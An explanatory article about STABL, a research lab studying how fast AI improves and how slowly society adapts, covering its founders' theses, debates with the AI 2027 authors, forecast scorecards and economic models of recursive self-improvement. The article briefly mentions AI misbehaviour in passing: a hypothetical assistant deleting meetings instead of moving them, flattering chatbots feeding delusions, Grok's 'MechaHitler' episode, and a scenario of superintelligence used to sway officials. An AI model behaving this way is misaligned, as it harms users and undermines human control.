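# STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab

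## What is STABL, and what does it plan to study?

The Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) is a nonprofit research organization that studies how fast artificial intelligence is improving and how society changes as people use it. Its founders, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, announced it on 10 November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but offices, hospitals and governments to change much more slowly, and they think this slower pace will largely determine when society feels the effects.

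Few people hold both of these expectations. Many heads of AI companies predict that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will bring a century of progress in a few years, and their predictions hardly account for obstacles such as regulation. People who study the obstacles often want to protect existing jobs and rules from the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that too few people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously; the "quadrant" is the corner of a two-by-two chart where such people would sit. STABL's founders don't claim to be the only ones there. They intend to build on other organizations' work and hope to make room for new organizations.

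### The founders and their newsletter

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy, according to Princeton's *Bio* page on him. He became known for his work on privacy and fairness. He led a project that uncovered how companies collect and use personal information, and he was among the first to show that machine-learning systems pick up cultural stereotypes. Kapoor earned his doctorate in computer science at Princeton. According to Princeton's *Bio* page on him, he will next be an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information. He starts in fall 2027, according to his home page, *Sayash Kapoor*.

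Bommasani is a senior research scholar at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). He was lead author of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and an independent expert chair for the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

The three had worked together long before STABL. Stanford HAI's *Rishi Bommasani* page lists a December 2023 policy brief on how to govern open foundation models, with all three among its ten authors. These are large, general AI models whose developers publish the trained model itself, so that anyone can run or alter it. In February 2024, Kapoor and Bommasani published a piece with two Stanford colleagues on how such models affect society. The subject matters for STABL because much of its agenda assumes that almost anyone will continue to have access to very capable models.

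Kapoor and Narayanan also write a newsletter, which now has more than 90,000 readers. It was first called *AI Snake Oil*, also the title of their 2024 book, which Kapoor (2025) describes in his CV as being about what AI can and can't do. In 2025 they published a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity that spreads gradually and under human control. The response surprised them, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called the essay the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed the newsletter after the essay on 9 September 2025.

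*AI Snake Oil* had dealt with AI's present and near-term effects, but under the new name the two wanted to write about the medium term. They are also turning the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. Princeton University lists the book as in preparation with its press.

The word "normal" has caused some confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to disagree with people who treat AI as an exception to everything known about technology, not to suggest that AI is dull or that its consequences are easy to foresee. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but they doubted that it would convey this disagreement.

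Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic about foresight than many of the forecasters they disagree with. AI companions, and chatbots whose flattery feeds users' delusions, surprised most observers. The wave of AI-driven election manipulation that many people had predicted had not arrived when they wrote. Their strongest example is a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor found its technical predictions eerily accurate and its social predictions mostly wrong even in direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the second point. One forecaster and a few surprises are thin evidence that nobody can work out AI's social effects from its capabilities. But if that is roughly right, those effects have to be measured, which is a good case for a lab like STABL.

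The founders had already begun on the measuring. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published a critique, written with Bommasani and two others, of a claim by Google. The company had announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire computer operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a computer and the web.) The critics pointed out that:

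- the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google did not disclose how many attempts it took to produce it;
- Google never defined what would have counted as human help;
- nobody had checked whether the agents copied existing code, although simple operating systems are a common undergraduate project and examples are easy to find online;
- Google released neither the prompt, the code nor the logs, so no outsider could check the result.

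They also asked about the scaffold, the software and instructions around a model that let it act as an agent. Google's scaffold had specialized roles and a separate agent to catch cheating, and it might have suited this one task unusually well. But the critics gave Google credit for publishing the exact cost, $916.92, and took the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long stretches on some kinds of task without getting stuck.

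### Four theses

The founders open their announcement with four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits. A general-purpose technology changes many industries and leads to further inventions, as electricity led to the light bulb and then the refrigerator.

The second thesis is that human and organizational change will set the pace of society's transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, and it limits what anyone gains by speeding up the other steps. If a restaurant has one small oven, chopping vegetables twice as fast will not get dinner to the table much sooner. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but the clinical trials that follow still take years.

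Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, including the changes people make to use it well. A firm that has bought video-calling software and still flies its staff to every meeting has the technology, but diffusion has barely begun there. For AI to diffuse, companies have to build products around new capabilities, employers have to reorganize work, and both have to deal with regulation. The thesis is comparative, so capabilities could still matter a great deal. It would count against the thesis if organizations transformed themselves within months each time a better model came out.

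The third concerns institutions, which the founders define broadly as the established ways in which people organize knowledge, work and government. They see institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, but think they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. These views are in some tension, since reform unsettles the institutions that are supposed to provide stability. The founders accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to people who make the status quo a goal in itself. Their example is the resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

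In their fourth thesis, the founders call for a broad portfolio of defenses against AI's risks. Alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend, is only one of them. If someone asks an AI assistant to free up an afternoon, for example, a misaligned assistant might delete the meetings instead of moving them. Another possible defense is non-proliferation, or limiting who can obtain highly capable models. The founders want resilience to become central, and they call it the most neglected part of the portfolio today. Resilience is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever causes it and with whatever model. Smoke alarms, fire doors and a good fire brigade make a town resilient to fire, whoever starts it, while non-proliferation would be like controlling who can buy matches.

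The fourth thesis follows only partly from the second. Slow adoption gives society some time to prepare for the accidents and disruption that adoption brings, but this argument doesn't hold for deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in a May 2026 essay, noting that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and how much defenders can do to shift the balance. Someone could accept everything STABL's founders believe about slow economic change and still think they are too relaxed about misuse.

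### The research agenda

The founders base four main research directions on these views. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they want to measure the pace of progress. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to work on ways of reducing risk that go beyond alignment and non-proliferation. They also think institutions will shape the outcome, so they want to study what happens after people adopt AI. For this, Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure specific benefits and harms, study disruption in labor markets and elsewhere, and propose ways to strengthen resilience and renew institutions.

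In medicine, discussion often stops once someone has pointed out that clinical trials hold back new drugs. The founders would go on to ask, for instance, what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation, or how regulators could work differently.

The first of the four directions is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI automates AI research and each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Many forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on this loop, because better systems would do the research faster or better, and progress would no longer have to wait for human researchers. People disagree about how far the loop would run, because some steps in research may resist automation and become bottlenecks.

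The founders think that most existing tests are a poor guide to whether the loop has begun, because they mainly use verifiable tasks, where a program or a fixed measure can check success. A crossword is verifiable because the solver's grid can be compared with the printed solution. Open-ended tasks have no such check. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to know why customers have stopped coming has to decide what to look into, which explanations to test, and when the answer is good enough to act on. Much research is similar. AI has improved rapidly on verifiable tasks, and the founders see a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

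STABL plans to study that gap through CRUX, a project that runs long, messy, open-ended evaluations of AI agents. Some of these test whether agents can do AI research. In the first such test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The founders intend to repeat the tests regularly with newer models and better scaffolds. They will need to, because forecasters most need to know the trend, and a failure by one year's agents is weak evidence of how the next year's will perform.

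Kapoor and colleagues put RSI first on the agenda even though they doubt most forecasts of it. They say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most of those forecasts, so evidence on RSI helps to test the two models against each other and could give early warning of what is coming. But in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that their general framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a better design can't remove them. Strong evidence of RSI would mean that the founders had misjudged the pace of capabilities, but by their own account it would not refute the second thesis. Only evidence about diffusion could do that, so the less dramatic parts of the agenda are at least as important as the work on RSI.

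Besides measurement, STABL plans to do "analysis and advocacy" on reducing risk. The founders say their worldview and prior beliefs about AI progress will inform which questions they ask and how they answer them. Every research group has such beliefs, though few publish a list of them. These beliefs can influence results more when researchers choose an open-ended task and decide what counts as failure than when they score a multiple-choice test. Expert reviewers offer some protection against this, as does publishing logs and prompts, which the founders wanted Google to do.

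### Organization and funding

STABL has its own website and newsletter, separate from *AI as Normal Technology*. In presenting its worldview and outlining its agenda, the founders do not name a funder, budget, governing board or any staff besides themselves, or explain how they will divide their time between STABL and their universities. The research closest to the agenda so far began before the launch. CRUX was already running, and Princeton University lists a 2026 preprint on whether agents can conduct open-ended AI research and another, by the three founders and nine co-authors, on trends in agent evaluation.

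Funding matters more for STABL than for most small research groups. In their critique of Google's operating system, the founders and their co-authors argued that evaluations of long, realistic tasks need a rigor and credibility that AI companies are unlikely to bring to claims about their own products, and they urged universities, nonprofits and governments to run such evaluations. STABL is a nonprofit that proposes to do this, so how far outsiders can rely on its results will depend partly on who pays for them.

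## Why do its founders expect society to change more slowly than AI?

STABL's view that people and organizations will set the pace of change comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in which Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades. They presented this as the median outcome and gave no probabilities. They said they were setting out a worldview, and that answering every counterargument would have made the essay several times longer.

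Kapoor and Narayanan start from the idea that AI does good or harm only once people use it. A model that can design a new drug cures nobody while it is only on a laboratory's computers. They think each step from the laboratory to everyday use takes time, and that a better model does little to shorten most of them.

### From invention to adaptation

The essay's framework comes from older research on how innovations spread, and it has four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Product development, which Kapoor and Narayanan call innovation, turns those methods into something people can use. The last two stages together make up diffusion. In early adoption, individuals work out what a product is good for and where it goes wrong. In adaptation, organizations, whole industries and sometimes laws change to suit it. Each stage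 has its own example, its own yardstick and its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
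| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Law shows that a capable model can still be far from a useful product. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of people taking the bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that a high score reveals very little about whether a model can practice law. Chatbots can also be unreliable, and some lawyers who used them have had to admit to citing cases that didn't exist.

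In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan gave reasoning models as an example of how slow early adoption can be. These models work through a problem before they answer, and they can do many things that earlier models couldn't. Yet about a year after they first came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. But with GPT-5, OpenAI added a switch that picks the model automatically, so users no longer needed to know when to choose a reasoning model. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the use of reasoning models then rose dramatically.

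Adaptation is harder to speed up. Narayanan asked O'Reilly's audience to suppose that AI could write a large company's software from a prompt. Vendors would then have no reason to sell the same package to thousands of clients and make them all adapt their work to it. Developers would instead work with each client to generate software for that company, or even for one team. Narayanan expects a change like this to take decades, and thinks its speed depends little on how fast the models improve.

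The essay also argues that slow adoption will slow down invention. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, software entrepreneur Steve Newman's review of the essay. Self-driving cars improved by a similar loop, in which each version gathered the data for the next, but they took over two decades because nobody could safely put thousands of cars on the road while they still drove badly. Kapoor and Narayanan think much of what AI still has to learn is more like driving than chess. Companies keep some of the knowledge secret and have never written down much of the rest, and finding out how a drug or an economic policy works means trying it on people.

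STABL's case doesn't depend on this last claim, because Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI's effects would be slow even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast. The claim has held up less well than the rest of their essay. AI has advanced extremely quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers and a model can practice without waiting for customers. The claim may still be right about medicine or economic policy.

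### The electric factory

Factory electrification is the essay's main historical parallel. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners who switched to electricity tended to keep this layout and gained little. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and could put power wherever the work needed it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change in the United States between 1880 and 1930. Electric motors reduced the energy the machinery needed, but Devine thought the greater output from the same capital and labor mattered more.

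Factories took decades to switch to electric power. Engineers had most of the basic technology by the early 1890s, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, but electricity supplied only 5% of factory power in 1900. Its share reached 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of manufacturers in North Carolina, gives a similar figure of 80% for 1930. Economists know much less about how electricity affected individual factories and their workers than about when factories switched, because the original records of the manufacturing census no longer exist, according to the study.

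The founders accept that AI can reach users faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to buy motors and wait for a power supply, whereas a company like OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has sped up diffusion only slightly, because people still have to change how they work. They also think it explains why AI seems to be spreading faster than it is. People used to have years to get used to a technology before they could afford it, and now they have to decide about each new use of AI as soon as they hear of it.

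The history of electrification supports the founders' main point, since many factories had electricity well before they made good use of it. But it doesn't support a specific estimate of how many years AI's effects will take, because some of the delay came from building power stations and replacing equipment, and much of AI's spread can happen without those steps.

### Where mistakes are costly

Most people would want to keep limits on how fast some uses of AI spread. In earlier work, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of mistreatment. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical formulas that were decades old. More complex methods were rare, and none used transformers, the design behind large language models.

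Safety is a major reason. The more complicated a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Regulators also enforce some caution, through medical device supervision in the United States and the European Union's rules for high-risk AI. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore predicted that AI would keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

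### The dispute with the *AI 2027* team

The most detailed criticism of the essay came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose members include the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argued that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Kapoor and Narayanan had focused instead on the most cautious institutions, which are a poor guide to it. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open ChatGPT.

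They cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors in that survey used AI, but many used it for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things, and neither shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor found it striking that the two sides disagreed so much about the present, and concluded that researchers should put more effort into measuring what is happening now.

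Competition could also force cautious organizations to hurry. Second Thoughts considered whether nimble startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might beat more careful rivals. The essay argues that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that the law, customers and the fear of lawsuits will punish companies that rush. This argument is strongest where a company bears the consequences of its own mistakes. The AI Futures Project offered a counterexample in Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. An airline could not treat a faulty autopilot that way. Competition will probably speed up adoption a great deal in some industries and very little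 in others.

A related objection is that AI could do the work of adoption itself. People had to rearrange jobs around earlier technologies, but a sufficiently capable AI might adapt to jobs as they are. The AI Futures Project called AI "near-trivial to integrate" because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the parts of a job that AI can speed up are rarely the bottlenecks. Earlier technologies have already removed many of the easy bottlenecks, and those that remain often come from regulation or from the difficulty of getting many people to change at once. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. In law, faster work may only feed an arms race, since neither client is better off if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions.

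This reply is convincing about air traffic control but much less so about, say, a small accounting firm. Much of the work of adopting AI is ordinary office work, like connecting databases, rewriting procedures and answering the staff's questions, and AI can increasingly do it. But AI can't grant a license or accept legal responsibility, so the founders' case is strongest where the bottleneck is permission rather than labor.

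Other critics doubt that the history of technology is a good guide to AI, since no earlier motor or computer could reason. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objected that an AI capable of this would think much as people do, and that "normal" is a strange word for it. The founders answer that they only want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. But this answer assumes that AI's similarities to those technologies matter more than its ability to reason.

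The AI Futures Project made the same point about learning. It argued that self-driving cars may have needed two decades, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so there must be much faster ways to learn, and future AI might find them. This is a good argument against any fixed limit on how fast AI can acquire a skill. It is a weaker argument that AI will spread quickly, because a regulator may want to see millions of safe miles from a driverless fleet even if the software needed little practice.

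The two sides also disagreed about how far AI could surpass people. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They thought good human forecasters were already close to the limit because chance plays such a large part in deciding elections. If so, even a very capable AI would be less able to overcome obstacles than its admirers expect. Alexander saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant a biological limit, since people get better at forecasting by using better data and tools, including AI.

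More recent evidence bears on the forecasting half of this prediction. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, when the essay came out, they had led by about 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The prediction has held so far, but narrowly. Kapoor and Narayanan will look right about the limit if the bots level off near their current performance, but Alexander will look right if the bots keep improving at close to their recent rate.

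The AI Futures Project raised another objection, which is the hardest for STABL to answer. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies are good at using AI, face little regulation and have strong reasons to use their newest models for research. If AI then improves itself to the point of superintelligence, the companies could use it to get around other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The group admits that factories would change more slowly, because the robots have to be built first. On this view, the founders could be right that hospitals, schools and most offices will be slow to change, but still be wrong about how soon the world changes.

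Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement (RSI) would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles outside the AI systems would remain. They conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve RSI. They also said that if they are wrong, their whole view is probably wrong. They declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt the two sides were mostly talking past each other. But they have debated members of the *AI 2027* team several times, and in 2025 they were working with them on a joint statement of what they agree on.

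### What changed by November 2026

STABL's founders still hold the essay's core views. They link to it when they write that human and organizational change will be the bottleneck. They still reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic determines what happens to society, and they still see resilience as the main answer to AI's dangers.

The founders no longer give a timescale. In the essay they predicted "decades", but in their 2026 theses they claim only that society will change more slowly than AI. If AI reached some level of ability in two years and society took ten to absorb it, that claim would be correct, but the prediction of decades would have been badly wrong. The number of years matters far more than which is slower to a government deciding how soon to retrain workers or rewrite its laws.

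The founders also give more weight to AI's progress than they once did. Kapoor and Narayanan always said that their argument would hold even if capabilities improved rapidly, but they spent much of the essay on reasons to doubt such improvement, including the weakness of benchmarks. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, interpreted them as saying that AI would have substantial consequences but was very unlikely to transform the human condition. Kapoor and colleagues now say plainly that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

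Their treatment of RSI has changed more. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and said they rarely discussed it because they didn't expect it to produce superintelligence. RSI is now the first item on STABL's agenda. This makes sense if they have their own footnote in mind, because they have good reason to watch for something that would make them more likely to be wrong.

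Their tone about institutions also differs. In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and in slides on it they described society's preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track", with work to do. The STABL announcement opens by saying that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, because controlling a technology and adapting to it are different problems, but the announcement gives a stronger sense that something has to be done.

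### The two-by-two chart

Kapoor and colleagues explain their position with a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks.

The top left holds technological determinists, who believe that superintelligence will transform society by eliminating the bottlenecks. The founders put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who expect AI to be just as powerful and therefore concentrate on slowing its development. The bottom right holds people who treat today's professions, organizations and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The founders think these people are good at spotting bottlenecks, but object when they defend things like bans on legal advice from AI. STABL places itself at the top right, with people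 who take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously. The founders say little about the bottom left.

Their example of determinism is the prediction that a century of progress will fit into the next few years, and they link it to an essay of October 2024 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The essay is a surprising choice. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejected the opposite view, that social obstacles or a lack of data would leave it with very little to add. He then listed what would hold back even millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners:

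- Experiments take time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and one result often has to come before the next.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People have laws and habits, and governments are hard to change. Amodei gave nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that regulation or misplaced fear had held back.
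- Physical laws can't be broken.

Amodei's prediction is also narrower than the founders' summary of it. He expected 50 to 100 years of progress in biology to take 5 to 10 years once an AI that powerful arrived. In an online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader complained that Amodei gave the bottlenecks too much weight.

Amodei and STABL's founders still disagree about how much of the work of overcoming bottlenecks AI can do, and how much needs slow political and organizational effort by people. Amodei thinks the bottlenecks will be severe at first, but that AI will increasingly find ways around them. It might replace some animal experiments with tests on cells, or help to improve clinical trials. STABL's founders also want to know how to test drugs faster, so the two sides are partly looking at the same obstacles and remedies. A chart of who takes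 bottlenecks "seriously" can't show their disagreement, because Amodei takes them seriously too.

The wording of the axes also flatters STABL a little, because hardly anyone would admit to not taking something important seriously. The chart fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 warning that it was surprisingly hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They said the two rested on different accounts of how technology affects society, and that mixing them risked an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". STABL's position is better described as the normal-technology view with a higher estimate of how fast AI will improve, though the chart makes it look like a combination of what each side gets right.

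Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are hard to place for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), they dismiss the whole idea of superintelligence as a myth from 1990s science fiction. They see large language models as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganizing relations between people, as markets and bureaucracies are. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for advice is dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote the text it learned from, despite feeling alone with a machine.

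Like STABL, they are interested in institutions, distrust prediction, and would rather study the consequences of AI as they happen. But they don't want to freeze institutions in place. They see AI as a new stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that has been disrupting institutions for two centuries. They would presumably be on the right of the chart, lower than STABL, without sharing the conservatism that the founders find there.

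Farrell and Shalizi's low opinion of the technology is the weakest part of their case. They described language models as "jury-rigged" to produce text that loosely approximates human reasoning, which fits badly with what AI achieved in mathematics later that year. But their account of how AI changes relations between people doesn't depend on the models being poor reasoners, so it could also be right about a very capable AI.

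### What the forecasts got wrong

By late 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) had scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and people with excellent records at predicting world events underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

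The largest forecasting errors were about capabilities. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd reported that events overall had moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario many people had considered extreme. These results count against the 2025 essay's doubts about capabilities and fit STABL's newer expectation of rapid progress.

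Forecasters were too cautious about revenue as well. The best of them expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Revenue is partly a measure of diffusion, because people and companies don't usually keep paying for something they never use. These figures are therefore evidence against slow early adoption. They are much weaker evidence about adaptation, because a firm can buy a subscription for every employee and carry on working exactly as before.

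The forecasts were more accurate about social change. Most people expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%, still a small share. Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. The contrast between AI's 94% on FrontierMath and a largely unchanged economy fits the theory of STABL's founders. It isn't strong evidence for that theory yet, because people who expect a much faster transformation, including Todd, also thought the economy would look roughly normal at this stage.

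## What do the usual measures say about AI automating AI research?

People usually judge how close AI companies are to recursive self-improvement (RSI) from economic models, scored tests of research engineering, the companies' own figures and experts' forecasts.

### How AI could speed up its own progress

AI companies improve their models partly by using more computing power (compute) and partly by finding better software, such as training methods that get the same result from less compute. The software gains have been large. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. People did most of the research behind those gains. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI would do it instead, and each improvement would help with the next.

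A standard equation from the economics of innovation shows when this loop would speed up:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^a

Here A is the level of AI software, L is the amount of research effort, and dA/dt is the rate at which the software improves. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort makes the software improve about 52% faster. The exponent b measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the software gets better. If b is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about 29%. Industries from farming to semiconductors have had this problem and needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate.

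If AI supplies the effort, so that L rises in proportion to A, the percentage growth rate is A^(a−b). Whether growth speeds up or slows down then depends on which exponent is larger. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the last, and with the values swapped, it takes about 7% more.

These small differences add up over ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold improvement. If the first doubling takes a year, all ten take about seven and a half years when progress is speeding up and almost fourteen when it is slowing down. When progress is speeding up, the equation gives infinitely good software after about 15 years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

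In the equation, AI could take over all of the research and progress could still slow down, if improvements become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. An intelligence explosion is therefore not guaranteed, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow because an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines.

Cunningham and eight other economists used a fuller version of this model to estimate how strong the loop is today. AI software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. That makes a and b about equal, so the result depends on whether better software raises research effort proportionally.

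They measured model capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

The economists estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from using AI for programming, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. If that is right, AI is speeding up AI research, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating without more people and more compute.

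The estimate is very rough. Engineers probably overestimate how much Claude helps them, so the true average may be below 9%. But the gain per point seems to have risen during those months, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the current figure could be higher than the average.

Some disagreements about whether RSI has begun are about what the term means. Some people use it for any feedback in which AI's abilities help improve AI, and by that definition it began a while ago. Others use it only for AI that improves itself without human help, or for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate.

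### What could weaken the loop

An AI model can propose a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but an AI company still has to run them on expensive chips. OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If research needs both ideas and experiments, a company with a fixed number of chips soon gains little from more ideas. Some software improvements also work best in very large training runs, so a company may need more compute to benefit from them.

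Tasks that only people can do have a similar effect. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and none of the other half, the researcher could get at most twice as much done. A common candidate for such a task is judging which problems are worth pursuing, which researchers often call "taste".

In the equation, both bottlenecks make research effort grow more slowly than the software. Suppose each doubling of A raises L by 74% instead of 100%, which makes L equal to A^0.8. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling of A then takes slightly longer than the last, so progress no longer accelerates.

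Progress might also come in spurts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot is much less useful once the low-hanging fruit has been picked, which happens quickly. Some gains also have a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

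AI companies can loosen some of these limits by earning more money and buying more chips, which adds another feedback loop to the model. But they also need electricity, investors and places to build. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

None of this proves that the loop will stay weak. In a research note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, two of the economists said they didn't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

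Even if the loop speeds up AI progress, it may not improve every kind of capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become much better at making training code efficient without becoming much better at managing a hospital. The economists think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. They expect it mainly in work that a computer can check, such as programming, games and mathematics.

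The STABL founders' account of slow social change could stand almost unchanged if only narrow capabilities accelerated, but it would be harder to defend if the gains spread more widely. For example, an AI optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a way to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

### Tests with a fixed score

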